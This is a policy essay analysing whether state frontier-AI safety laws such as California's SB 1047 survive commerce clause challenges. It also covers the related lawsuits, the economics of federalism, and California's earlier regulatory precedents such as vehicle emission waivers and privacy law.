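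### Whether harm averted in other states counts

The test weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the case about takeover offers, a majority held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. To the extent that the Illinois law burdened transactions outside the state, it had no local benefit to offset that burden.

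California has about 12 percent of the country's people. If it could count only that share of the $130 million benefit, it would have about $16 million to weigh against $50 million in costs. Courts count costs to commerce nationwide but only local benefits, so a law that protects all Americans equally can look worse under the test than it is.

The Advocates for Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* makes a related criticism of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, calling their protection of residents "diffuse at best". This criticism does not distinguish between two kinds of benefit. A rule that prevented a power failure in Ohio might not help anyone in Fresno, but one that prevented the release of an engineered virus in Ohio would protect Fresno too, because the virus would spread. The second benefit is local even though the rest of the country shares it, just as a port's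 quarantine law protects the port as well as people inland.

The text of SB 1047 would have helped California show a local benefit. Its clause on cyberattacks covered only infrastructure that mattered to the state, and its clause on mass casualties mainly concerned weapons whose effects might cross borders. But California would have had a harder time identifying a local benefit if it had stopped a Seattle company from releasing a model only to customers in Ohio.

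Where a law's burdens fall also matters, because several justices view Pike mainly as a way to detect hidden protectionism. Barrett wrote that a law may be discriminatory if its burdens fall "incommensurately and inexplicably" on people outside the state. SB 1047's heaviest burdens would have fallen on California's own companies, so a judge would have had little reason to suspect protectionism.

### Why a model is harder to divide than a pork supply

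In *Ross*, Gorsuch and three colleagues reasoned that pork producers had several ways to limit their losses. They could give all their pigs more room, keep compliant pork separate for California, or stop selling there. They could also pass some of the cost on to Californians, and costs that a state's law imposes on its own consumers do not count against the law. Critics of state AI laws are partly right to say that a developer has none of these options.

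Frazier argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that building new pig pens to supply California is feasible, whereas training a second frontier model for the rest of the country is a "billion dollar undertaking". But SB 1047 would not have required a second model, because one safety protocol would have served every state. The objection would be far stronger against a law that restricted what a model may learn. If California had required developers to leave virology out of their training data, medical researchers in Boston would also have had to use the weaker model.

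Even then, training is only the first stage of making a product. A developer can add filters, change the instructions a model receives or switch off features for users in one state, all without retraining the model. Meta turned off some of its camera effects in Texas and Illinois in 2022 because of those states' laws on facial data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 after a privacy regulator intervened. These examples show that companies can vary access and features by place, but not that they can vary how a model was trained, which is what much of SB 1047 concerned.

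A developer can leave the California market by blocking users there by internet address and refusing to bill customers in the state. Some people would get around the block, but the developer would no longer be seeking their business. Kavanaugh thought that pork producers could not afford to give up a state with 13 percent of the country's pork consumers. An AI company would find leaving at least as hard, since its corporate customers elsewhere have employees and users in California. Gorsuch replied that if market size mattered, small states would have more power to regulate than large ones.

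On a literal reading, SB 1047's duties would have bound a Seattle company even if it blocked every Californian. This was a worse problem for California than the size of its market. Roberts considered the burden in *Ross* substantial because he believed that farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply anyway. The farm groups had to argue that this was a practical effect of how the industry worked, while a challenger to SB 1047 could have cited the bill's text.

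Neither blocking nor separation is possible for open weights, so California's rule would in effect have governed their release nationwide, much as Arizona's limit on train length governed trains all the way to El Paso. But the local benefit is also greater, because a developer cannot take the weights back once people have copied them. A state can order a company to withdraw a dangerous online service after it causes harm, but with open weights any protection has to come before release.

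The farm groups admitted that producers could pass on some of their costs, but they did not allege facts showing that consumers outside California would pay. A developer could make a better case because it usually charges one national price for a subscription. If a company recovered $10 million a year from 10 million subscribers, each would pay an extra dollar a year, on top of $240 for a typical $20 monthly plan. Californians would pay about $1.2 million of the total and people in other states $8.8 million. A free chatbot or a downloadable model has no price to raise, but users of the free chatbot might get lower usage limits or more advertising instead.

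Opponents are therefore right that a state's rule on frontier models spreads its cost across the country more completely than a rule on pork does. But under Pike, the size of the burden matters as well as its reach, and a dollar per subscriber is a small burden wherever subscribers live. SB 1047 would probably have survived a challenge based on cost alone. The strongest challenge would have combined the bill's unlimited scope with good evidence that companies would have stopped publishing model weights.

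### Lawsuits over state AI laws

No court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier safety law violates the commerce clause, and nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has filed the most relevant lawsuits, challenging three other kinds of state AI law. Only its Colorado case includes a commerce clause claim.

| State law | Federal district court and filing date | Commerce clause claim? | Outcome |
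|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013: disclosure of training data | Central District of California, December 29, 2025 | No | Preliminary injunction denied in March 2026; xAI appealed |
| Colorado SB 24-205: discrimination by AI systems | Colorado, April 9, 2026 | Yes | State agreed not to enforce the law pending a motion for an injunction |
| Minnesota HF 1606: ban on AI tools that undress people in images | Minnesota, July 27, 2026 | No | Preliminary injunction denied on September 4, 2026; xAI appealed |

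Colorado's law would have required developers and users of AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about people. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI alleged that the law regulated companies outside the state and burdened interstate commerce. The company also made free speech, vagueness and equal protection claims.

On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. Colorado's was the only state AI law that President Trump's December 2025 order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order listed burdens on interstate commerce among the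 grounds for federal suits against state AI laws. But the department's complaint relied on equal protection, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains, and did not include xAI's commerce claim.

The choice may reflect how weak the commerce argument is without an act of Congress behind it. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order had objected that the department would bring constitutional challenges without "a clear congressional command to displace state law".

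The court does not appear to have ruled on xAI's commerce claim, and it may never do so. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the law. If so, a judge would have little reason to decide whether the old version was constitutional.

Of the three laws, AB 2013 is the closest to a frontier transparency law because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to systems made available to Californians. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI challenged the law under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The district court found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), and xAI filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit on May 15. A Ninth Circuit ruling on free speech grounds could affect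 SB 53's disclosure duties while leaving the commerce question open.

In Minnesota, xAI argued only that the law restricted speech. The Justice Department filed a statement in August supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing to sue, and did not discuss whether the company's constitutional argument was likely to succeed. That reasoning could matter for the frontier laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect on January 1, 2027. By early December 2026, developers had let more than eleven months pass without suing since Hochul first signed New York's law, eight since she signed the amended version, and about five since Pritzker signed Illinois's.

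## The economics of who bears the costs and who gains the safety

A state safety law could survive every constitutional challenge and still come from the wrong level of government. Legislators in Sacramento answer to Californians, so they may pass a bad law or reject a good one without hurting their own voters if most of its costs or benefits fall on people elsewhere. This problem belongs to fiscal federalism, the branch of economics concerned with which level of government should do what. Most of the field's examples are taxes and public services, as in the survey *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024), but the reasoning also applies to safety rules.

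### Oates's decentralization theorem

The American economist Wallace Oates published the field's best-known result, the decentralization theorem, in 1972. If people in Vermont want strict limits on wood smoke and people in Texas would rather have cheap heating, a single national limit cannot suit both, but separate state limits can.

*The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) sets out the theorem's conditions. People must want different things, and those who want similar things must live in the same places, or local choice gains nothing. There must also be no spillovers, meaning that one state's policy does not help or harm people outside it, and no economies of scale, meaning that 50 state programs cost no more in total than one national program.

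The proof takes one line if each state's benefits and costs depend only on its own rule:

sum of the highest (benefit − cost) that each state can reach with its own rule ≥ highest total (benefit − cost) under one common rule

Each state could adopt the rule the national government would have chosen, so the states together cannot do worse by choosing separately, and they do better where their preferences differ.

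The proof fails when a rule has spillovers, because the state weighs costs and benefits without counting everyone the rule affects. A town that builds a park for its residents ignores the benefit to visitors from the next town, so it builds too little. California would likewise leave out the benefit to a hospital in Ohio that criminals might otherwise have attacked with a stolen model.

Safety rules for frontier models violate nearly all of Oates's conditions. Their benefits and costs both cross state lines, and one safety protocol can serve the whole country. Vermonters and Texans may well want different levels of caution, but they use the same trained model. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the market. It argues that federal regulation makes the most sense for model development, because developers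 pay enormous costs up front, can serve another customer cheaply and sell fairly similar products. It would leave many uses of AI, such as judging mortgage applications, to the states.

This does not prove that the federal government should always take over when there are spillovers. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local control is better if spillovers are weak, because the gains from tailoring policy to local wishes outweigh the losses. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) found that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central control. These models also assume that the central government acts, but *The Federalist’s Dilemma* (Razis and Cooper, 2025) notes that Congress had passed only modest AI legislation when the states stepped in.

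### When a state's answer differs from the nation's

Suppose a rule averts harm worth B to the whole country and costs the whole country C. A state receives a share b of the benefit and bears a share c of the cost. If each government counts only its own people:

the nation adopts the rule if B > C

the state adopts the rule if b × B > c × C, which is the same as B/C > c/b

The two answers are guaranteed to agree only if the state's share of the cost equals its share of the benefit. The hypothetical figures below show how much the answers can differ.

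Suppose a security rule that makes developers guard their models against theft would avert $1 billion of expected harm and cost $400 million. The rule would be well worth having. But California would get 12 percent of the benefit, in line with its share of the population, and bear 60 percent of the cost, because most developers are there. If it counted only its own $120 million benefit and $240 million cost, it would reject the rule.

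A hypothetical licensing rule makes developers wait months for permission to release a model. It averts $400 million of expected harm and costs $900 million. A state with no developers receives 6 percent of the benefit ($24 million) and bears 1 percent of the cost ($9 million), so it adopts the rule. The state gains $15 million, and the rest of the country loses $515 million.

| | Security rule in California | Licensing rule in a state without developers |
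|---|---|---|
| National benefit and cost | $1,000 million and $400 million | $400 million and $900 million |
| State's benefit and cost | $120 million and $240 million | $24 million and $9 million |
| State's decision | Reject | Adopt |
| Best decision for the country | Adopt | Reject |
| State's benefit and cost if its cost share matched its benefit share | $120 million and $48 million | $24 million and $54 million |
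| State's decision in that case | Adopt | Reject |

With these shares, California would adopt only rules whose national benefits were more than five times their costs. The state without developers would adopt any rule whose benefits exceeded a sixth of its costs.

This complicates the usual complaint that California should not set terms for everyone else. Because so many developers are based there, California has a reason to regulate too little, while states that host none of the industry are more likely to overregulate. For the same reason, a law's passage in California is stronger evidence of its merits than passage elsewhere. If legislators in a state that bears most of a rule's cost weigh that cost and still find the rule worthwhile, it is probably worthwhile for the country.

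The other states could in principle pay California to adopt the security rule. They would gain $880 million in safety and bear $160 million in costs, so they could easily cover the $120 million that California would lose. Oates proposed a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of a local program's cost and pays more where spillovers are larger. A grant covering 80 percent of California's cost would reduce it to $48 million. But it is hard to imagine Congress paying California to regulate AI companies, and it is not obvious who should receive the money, since the cost would fall mostly on companies and their workers.

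### Who pays when a developer complies

The 60 percent figure depends on the assumption that a cost to a California company falls mostly on Californians. They do bear some of it, since a rule that slows a developer down may reduce some San Francisco engineers' earnings and the state's income tax revenue. But shareholders and customers bear costs too, and most of them live outside California. Alphabet and Meta have shareholders all over the world, and Microsoft and Amazon, both based in the Seattle area, have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some compliance spending is also income for Californians, such as auditors in the Bay Area.

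Let f be the fraction of the cost that stays in California, and suppose that the rest falls on owners and users across the country in proportion to population. Then:

California's share of the cost = f + 0.12 × (1 − f)

A 60 percent share implies that about 55 percent of the cost stays in the state. If less than about 20 percent stays there, California's cost falls below $120 million and it adopts the security rule. If none does, the cost is spread nationwide and California bears 12 percent of it, the same as its share of the benefit, so its decision always matches the nation's. Even spillovers of 88 percent do not distort a state's decision if costs and benefits spill over in the same proportion.

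A state could even have a reason to regulate its own industry too strictly. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, pointed out that if a polluting company cannot move and some of its owners live elsewhere, a state can set excessively strict standards so that its residents get the clean air and outsiders pay for much of it. If companies can move, competition between states removes this incentive. Frontier developers have mostly stayed in California so far, so its legislature might be able to impose costs on out-of-state shareholders without losing many jobs.

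The record since 2024 only loosely fits the simple prediction that states will protect their own developers and demand more when others will pay. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the state's interest in protecting its developers, though the law that eventually took effect there required less. Illinois, where no frontier developer has its headquarters, added an audit requirement, which looks consistent with the prediction, but New York weakened its own act to match California's.

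The prediction is least accurate for the other 47 states, which have passed no frontier safety law. One likely reason is that enforcing a law costs the state money. A state with 0.2 percent of the country's people and the same share of the security rule's benefits and costs would gain $1.2 million on balance, which would not cover a $2 million enforcement office. It can also wait for California to act and get the safety for free.

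### Whether states race to the bottom

Another common argument for federal rules is that states will weaken their standards to compete for companies. Even if every state would prefer strict rules everywhere to lax rules everywhere, any one state can attract jobs by being slightly laxer than its neighbors, and a state that stays strict loses them. All the states therefore end up with lax rules. Lawyers call this a race to the bottom. It is a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off.

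Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, challenged the theory in a 1992 article on environmental law. He asked why competition among states should be different from competition among companies, which most people think is good for customers. A state in effect sells companies the right to locate there, in exchange for paying its taxes and following its pollution rules.

He relied on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for investment, which can move freely, while workers cannot. More investment raises wages but also brings pollution. Each state tightens its standard until tightening it further would cost residents more in wages than the cleaner air is worth to them. That standard is also the best one for the country as a whole, so competition between states does not cause a race to the bottom.

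Revesz described several exceptions to this result. A state that taxes investment by more than the cost of the services it provides will regulate too laxly, because each new factory brings in extra revenue. A state that subsidizes investment will regulate too strictly. In a model of industries with increasing returns to scale, competition could produce either outcome. That model is probably closer to frontier AI, where training is very expensive and each additional user costs little. California also collects a lot of revenue from technology workers' salaries and share sales, so it has some reason to be lax.

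Revesz also argued that a federal standard might only shift competition among states to other policies. If the federal government set the rules on pollution, a state could compete by relaxing its rules on worker safety. If the federal government set those too, the state could cut taxes. A federal safety law for frontier models would similarly leave states free to offer developers cheap electricity or tax breaks for data centers.

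Other legal scholars, including Peter Swire, disputed Revesz's account in the 1990s. Even if Revesz was right, his argument gives little support to state regulation of frontier models, because a stolen model could injure people anywhere. In the Oates and Schwab model, pollution stays in the state that allows it, and Revesz called harm that crosses state borders an "analytically unimpeachable" reason for federal action where states cannot bargain with one another.

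A race to the bottom also requires that companies be able to escape a rule by moving. Wiener meant SB 1047 to bind developers even if they left California, so Texas would have gained little by offering laxer rules. Connecticut and Maine took a different approach with their laws on labeling genetically modified food. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that each law would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones, so neither state had to act alone.

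Stout (2025), in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, uses "race to the bottom" for nearly the opposite problem, in which a company serving the whole country must meet the strictest requirement of any state. That can happen, but it is not a race, because the strict state is not trying to attract anyone. It is closer to the licensing example above, and the remedy would be a federal ceiling on state rules, whereas a race to the bottom calls for a federal floor.

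### States as laboratories

The most popular argument for state regulation comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice v. Liebmann* (1932). The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice, but Brandeis wrote that one courageous state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can adopt a policy that works, while the harm from a failed one is limited to the state that tried it.

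Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, replied that politicians who want another term have little reason to take such risks. They would rather copy a policy that has worked elsewhere than try one that might fail at home. Suppose a trial costs the first state $20 million and has a one-in-four chance of finding a policy worth $20 million to each of the 50 states. The expected benefit is $250 million for the country but only $5 million for the state that runs the trial, so that state waits for another to run it.

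States copy each other's laws. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation*, mentions a California trade law of 1931 that ten other states adopted word for word, including two serious typographical errors. He models two regions that each choose between a familiar policy and an untested one. Each region also learns from the other's trials, and how much it learns depends on how similar the regions are. Local governments ignore that benefit to their neighbors and usually experiment too little. A central government takes it into account but can try only one policy at a time.

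Strumpf found that the central government experiments more when a policy is likely to work equally well in every region. A rule for frontier models meets this condition, because the developers and their models are the same in California and Illinois. In his theoretical model, the case for local governments is stronger when several policies are untested, because a region learns more from trying a new one than from repeating its neighbor's trial. Frontier safety meets this condition too, since states could choose among disclosure, audits, liability and licensing.

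According to Andrews (2015), the economist Steven Callander also found that states may avoid paying for experiments that others can copy. California still went first on frontier safety. A state's politicians may want credit for going first, or may believe the danger is too great to wait. Strumpf cautioned that political ambition does not reliably produce more experiments, because this depends on how voters reward it.

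Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* that companies had to take positions they had avoided in Washington because SB 1047 had a real chance of passing. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had supported government oversight in general, but they resisted this bill. Because it never became law, the bill showed the country their position without imposing compliance costs. A bill stalled in Congress would probably not have revealed it.

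### Experiments on the whole market

Brandeis's argument depended on a failed experiment harming only the state that tried it. Oklahoma's ice law largely met that condition, but a rule that changes how a developer trains its only frontier model does not meet it. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reason that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment".

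Burk (1997) made this objection to state internet laws, arguing that if online services everywhere follow the strictest state's rule, no state can try a more lenient one. Thierer (2025) applied the argument to AI at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, where he testified that the ideal of states as policy laboratories fails when one or two large states set the rule for everyone. Rubenstein, who generally supports state regulation, concedes that states might then look like "a single lab with multiple locations".

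The loss is greatest for anyone who wants to measure whether a rule works. A good experiment compares people subject to a rule with similar people who are not. If a state bans companion chatbots for children, researchers can compare its children with those across the border. If California makes developers guard a model better, everyone in the country uses that same model, so researchers have no comparison group. California's deadline for reporting a serious incident is longer than New York's, but if a company meets the shorter deadline in both states, researchers can't learn from it how well the longer one works.

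Rare disasters would be almost impossible to study this way even if each state had its own models. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 500 and a rule cut it in half, researchers would expect one every 500 years without the rule and one every 1,000 years with it.

States can still learn how a law works in practice. Illinois will learn from 2028 whether qualified auditors exist, what they charge and whether they catch problems that developers missed. California can see whether developers' published frameworks contain anything useful. Researchers could compare companies just above the laws' revenue threshold with those just below it, although there may be too few of either. Congress would need these lessons, modest as they are, to write a workable law. A disclosure rule that works poorly also does little harm to people in other states.

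*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, suggested that states could "pioneer novel policies while working toward harmonization". These aims are in tension, because the more closely states copy one another's laws, the less it costs developers to comply and the less anyone learns from the differences.

Frazier suggested that states attach expiry dates and independent evaluations to their laws to make them more like real experiments. In *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), he argues that companies would run better experiments, because states cannot collect or act on nearly as much data as a technology company and may lack the will to amend rules that fall short. He is probably right about the data, but a company has even less incentive than California to pay for safety that mostly benefits others. If it bears the whole cost of a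 precaution and would suffer only 5 percent of the harm from a disaster, it will take only precautions whose total benefit is more than 20 times their cost.

### If the national rule is wrong

People who prefer state laws often add that a bad federal rule would apply to the whole country at once. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that federal control might not reduce the burden on developers, because a single regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of holding back useful technology.

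The argument is weaker for frontier models than for most products, since one state's mistake could affect the whole market. Stout argues that all governments should wait, because AI has so many uses that a regulatory error could spread through the economy, and because legislators will know more later. Waiting makes sense if a bad rule would be harder to undo than the harm it might have prevented. That may be true of a licensing system that drives small developers out of business. It is much less plausible for a duty to publish a safety framework, because a legislature can repeal that duty but nobody can recall a stolen model.

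State and federal mistakes also differ in who can correct them. Vermont, which has about 0.2 percent of the country's people, passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Most experts saw no added risk in the food, and national manufacturers faced much of the cost of labeling. Less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed an act that replaced it with a much weaker national standard. Congress can override a bad state law in this way. But if Congress passes a bad law and bars the states from legislating, only Congress can change it, and no state can try an alternative in the meantime.

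## California rules that became national standards

California has set rules for the rest of the country before, most famously on car exhaust, and supporters of SB 1047 cited that history. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener told Lofgren that the state had repeatedly legislated on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. After the veto, his office called it a missed opportunity for California to lead again, as it had on privacy and net neutrality. Those laws spread in very different ways, and one of the state's best-known technology laws never took effect.

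### How one state's rule spreads

When a state with many customers sets a strict rule for a product, companies comply because they want to keep selling there. If making a second, laxer version for everyone else would cost more than it saved, they sell the strict version everywhere. The rule then becomes a de facto national standard, although no other legislature has voted for it. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the California effect in a 1995 book.

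The rule can also spread when other governments adopt it. Companies that already comply have a reason to want the same rule elsewhere, because it would bind competitors that do not. *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022), WVTF's interview with Vogel, describes how German carmakers in the 1970s asked the European Commission for stricter emission rules because they already had to meet California's standards for the many cars they sold there.

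A company's choice between one version and two comes down to a simple comparison. Let k be the extra cost per unit of meeting California's rule, n the number of units sold in other states, and F the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for those states. The company applies the rule everywhere if:

k × n < F

Suppose the rule adds $100 to the cost of a car, and the company sells 1 million cars a year outside California. Applying the rule everywhere would cost an extra $100 million a year. If making a separate version for California cost $60 million a year, the company would build two versions. From the 1970s to the 1990s, carmakers often sold one version of a model in California and another in the other states.

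A company that adopts a safety protocol for a frontier model to comply with California law will use it for customers in every state. If the protocol costs $10 million, it costs no more when the model also has customers in Ohio, while training a second model for customers outside California could cost more than $100 million.

The comparison is different for a rule that stops a release. If California barred a company from selling a model that would earn $500 million a year in other states, the company would do better to block Californians and sell to everyone else. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases had no territorial limit, so under the bill's text a company could not have avoided the ban this way. A ban limited to releases in California might not have spread to other states.

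Evidence for the California effect is mixed. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with it in developing countries' exports of cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards. But *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what companies in each state spent on reducing pollution of all kinds from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". That makes sense if the effect works mainly through products, because a factory in Ohio can sell its goods in Los Angeles without meeting California's rules on smokestacks.

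### Bradford's conditions and frontier models

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, studied the same process in the European Union and named it the Brussels effect. She gave five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, the will to make strict ones, regulatory targets that cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that companies cannot cheaply vary from one market to another.

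California is a large market, accounting for roughly an eighth of American consumer spending in 2020, according to WVTF. But Meta withheld its multimodal models from the much larger European market in 2024, so a developer might give up California for a while if it disliked a rule enough.

California's ability to enforce a frontier AI law was less certain. The state's Air Resources Board has its own engineers and laboratories, and in 2020 voters created an agency to enforce privacy law. The nearest equivalent in SB 1047 was the Frontier Model Division, which the legislature removed from the bill in August 2024.

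Only the strictest rule changes what companies do. No other American rule in 2024 was as strict as SB 1047, but the EU's AI Act had just become law, with duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models due to start in August 2025. The Act might therefore have brought about some of the changes that supporters hoped for even without SB 1047, but probably not the annual audit or the protections for American whistleblowers.

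Bradford thought consumer markets were easier to regulate than investment because consumers rarely move to escape a rule. Californians are unlikely to move to another state to get a better chatbot. But they can download an open-weight model from a developer anywhere, so Bradford's reasoning applies only to models that developers keep on their own computers.

The last condition holds for training but not for much that happens afterward, since a developer can filter answers or switch off a feature in one state. SB 1047 mostly covered planning, security and testing, which are hard to do differently for each state. Its rules would therefore probably have become a national standard, as both supporters and opponents assumed.

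### Five precedents

| California law | What it required | Did companies apply it nationwide? | Did other governments follow? | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emission standards, from the 1960s | Cleaner exhaust than federal rules demanded | Sometimes | 17 other states adopted some of them; federal rules borrowed from them | Survived most challenges; fights over their repeal continue |
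| Data-breach notice law, in force 2003 | Tell Californians when an intruder gets their unencrypted personal data | Largely, after 2005 | Every other state; no general federal law | No successful challenge |
| Consumer Privacy Act, passed 2018 | Let people see their data, delete it and stop its sale | Some did | 17 states had such laws by May 2024; no federal law | Still in force |
| Net neutrality law, passed 2018 | No blocking, slowing or paid fast lanes by internet providers | Hard to tell | A few states; no federal statute | Industry's challenge failed in 2022 |
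| Age-Appropriate Design Code, passed 2022 | Assess and reduce risks to children from online services | It never took effect | Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont | Blocked in 2023 and again in 2025 |

Vehicle emissions rules are the strongest precedent. The first federal emission standards were "largely borrowed from California", according to a September 2026 opinion by Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. In 1988 California required new cars to carry devices that detect faults in their emission controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. California estimates that states following its standards accounted for 39.7 percent of new registrations of cars and light trucks.

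Carmakers have sometimes followed California without having to. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the state's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, but Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. Howell notes that they had already paid to update their fleets and that more of their customers wanted electric cars. Other carmakers, including Toyota and General Motors, lobbied for relief from the state's rules before Congress acted against those rules in 2025, according to Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026).

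The breach-notice law spread to other states, though hardly in the way Vogel described. A company can easily notify only the Californians on its list. ChoicePoint, which sold personal data, at first notified only about 35,000 Californians in early 2005, after criminals posing as customers had obtained the records of about 145,000 people. It notified the others after officials elsewhere protested. Other legislatures soon passed their own laws, and by 2018 all fifty states had one.

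Both sides in the dispute over SB 1047 can cite this history. California's breach disclosure rule exposed a problem nationwide that companies had been able to hide, and it cost little to obey. But Congress never replaced the state rules with a general law, so companies still deal with fifty versions that differ on deadlines and on what counts as personal data. The frontier safety laws in New York, Illinois and California (SB 53) are more alike than many of the breach laws are.

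The Consumer Privacy Act had a weaker effect on companies. Microsoft promised in 2019 to extend the act's main rights to customers throughout the country, but many other companies offered them only to Californians, which was easy to do because a website can ask users where they live. In May 2024 the attorneys general of California and 14 other states urged Congress not to override the privacy laws that 17 states had passed by then, LexBlog reports. California acted first, but most of the later states modeled their laws on Virginia's milder act of 2021.

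Critics of SB 1047 drew a different lesson from the same law. Rinehart (2024), in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, counted at least nine revisions to fix definitions in the 2018 act and the ballot measure that followed it, and argued that privacy rules had imposed serious costs on technology companies. The revisions are a fair warning about drafting, but they also show that California repeatedly corrected its mistakes while Congress failed to pass a privacy law.

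Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's net neutrality law. When he published an early outline of his AI proposal in 2023, his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* cited the law as an example of California leading the nation. California passed the law after the Federal Communications Commission had repealed similar federal rules and told states not to write their own. The Justice Department sued on the day the governor signed it, and California held off enforcement for more than two years. The federal government dropped its case in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against the industry in January 2022.

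The law's national effect is difficult to measure, because a ban on blocking websites does not change the conduct of a provider that never planned to block them. The clearest sign of an effect came in March 2021, when AT&T ended a program that let companies pay to exempt their data from customers' data limits. AT&T ended it outside California too, saying that the internet does not recognize state borders. As a precedent for SB 1047, the case shows that a state can defend a technology law against a hostile federal agency, but it shows much less about whether the law improved anything for people in other states.

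California's Age-Appropriate Design Code was a weaker example for supporters of SB 1047. Online services that children were likely to use would have had to assess the risks of their designs, and either estimate users' ages or give everyone strong privacy settings. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued on free speech grounds, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023. The Ninth Circuit upheld part of that order on August 16, 2024, less than two weeks before the Assembly voted on SB 1047. It held that California probably could not require companies to give their opinion on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and then to reduce that risk. The lower court blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

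SB 1047 also would have required companies to write down what harm their products might do. Its risk assessments were about weapons and cyberattacks, not about which lawful material a child might read, so California would have had a better defense. Still, a developer could have cited the ruling to challenge the protocol and the published reports. The code also shows that a law can influence other states even if it does not survive in its own state, since Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont passed versions of it while California's was being challenged in court.

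### The permission that Congress gave for cars

Congress expressly lets California set its own vehicle standards, but no statute does the same for AI. This is the main weakness in comparing the two.

The first federal law on vehicle emissions, passed in 1965, left states free to write their own rules. More states began to do so, and carmakers faced the prospect of what a federal appeals court later called an "anarchic patchwork". In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles but provided an exemption for California, as the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains.

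To use the exemption, California applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The state must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with the federal act's requirements for vehicle standards. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and has refused only one in full. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt standards identical to California's if they give carmakers two years' notice, but they cannot write their own.

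California did not need a waiver for SB 1047, because a waiver lifts a federal ban and in 2024 there was no federal ban on state AI safety laws. In that sense, the state's legal position was stronger than it is for cars. But AI has no equivalent of the compromise behind the car waiver. Congress decided that one state should experiment for everyone, and George Murphy, a California senator, told his colleagues in 1967 that the state would "act as a testing agent" for the country. Congress also limited carmakers to two sets of standards, while frontier developers have no such assurance and could in principle face fifty sets.

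California's claim to special treatment on cars also rested on local conditions. Its mountains and weather trap smog, and it has seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone pollution. Nothing similar makes Californians more vulnerable than other Americans to an engineered virus. Greenhouse gases are a closer comparison, because they do the same damage wherever a car emits them. Howell recounts that a trade group for oil refiners argued that climate change was not a problem particular to California. The EPA rejected that objection and granted the waiver in 2013, withdrew part of it in 2019 and restored it in 2022. A state that wants to lead in regulating a danger everyone shares should expect similar disputes, even when a statute supports it.

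### The 2025 resolutions and the lawsuits over them

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by simple majorities, while most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. For decades the EPA held that California's waivers were not rules, because each was a decision on one state's request. In February 2025, however, it sent three waivers to Congress as rules. One covered the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and the others covered trucks and heavy-duty engines.

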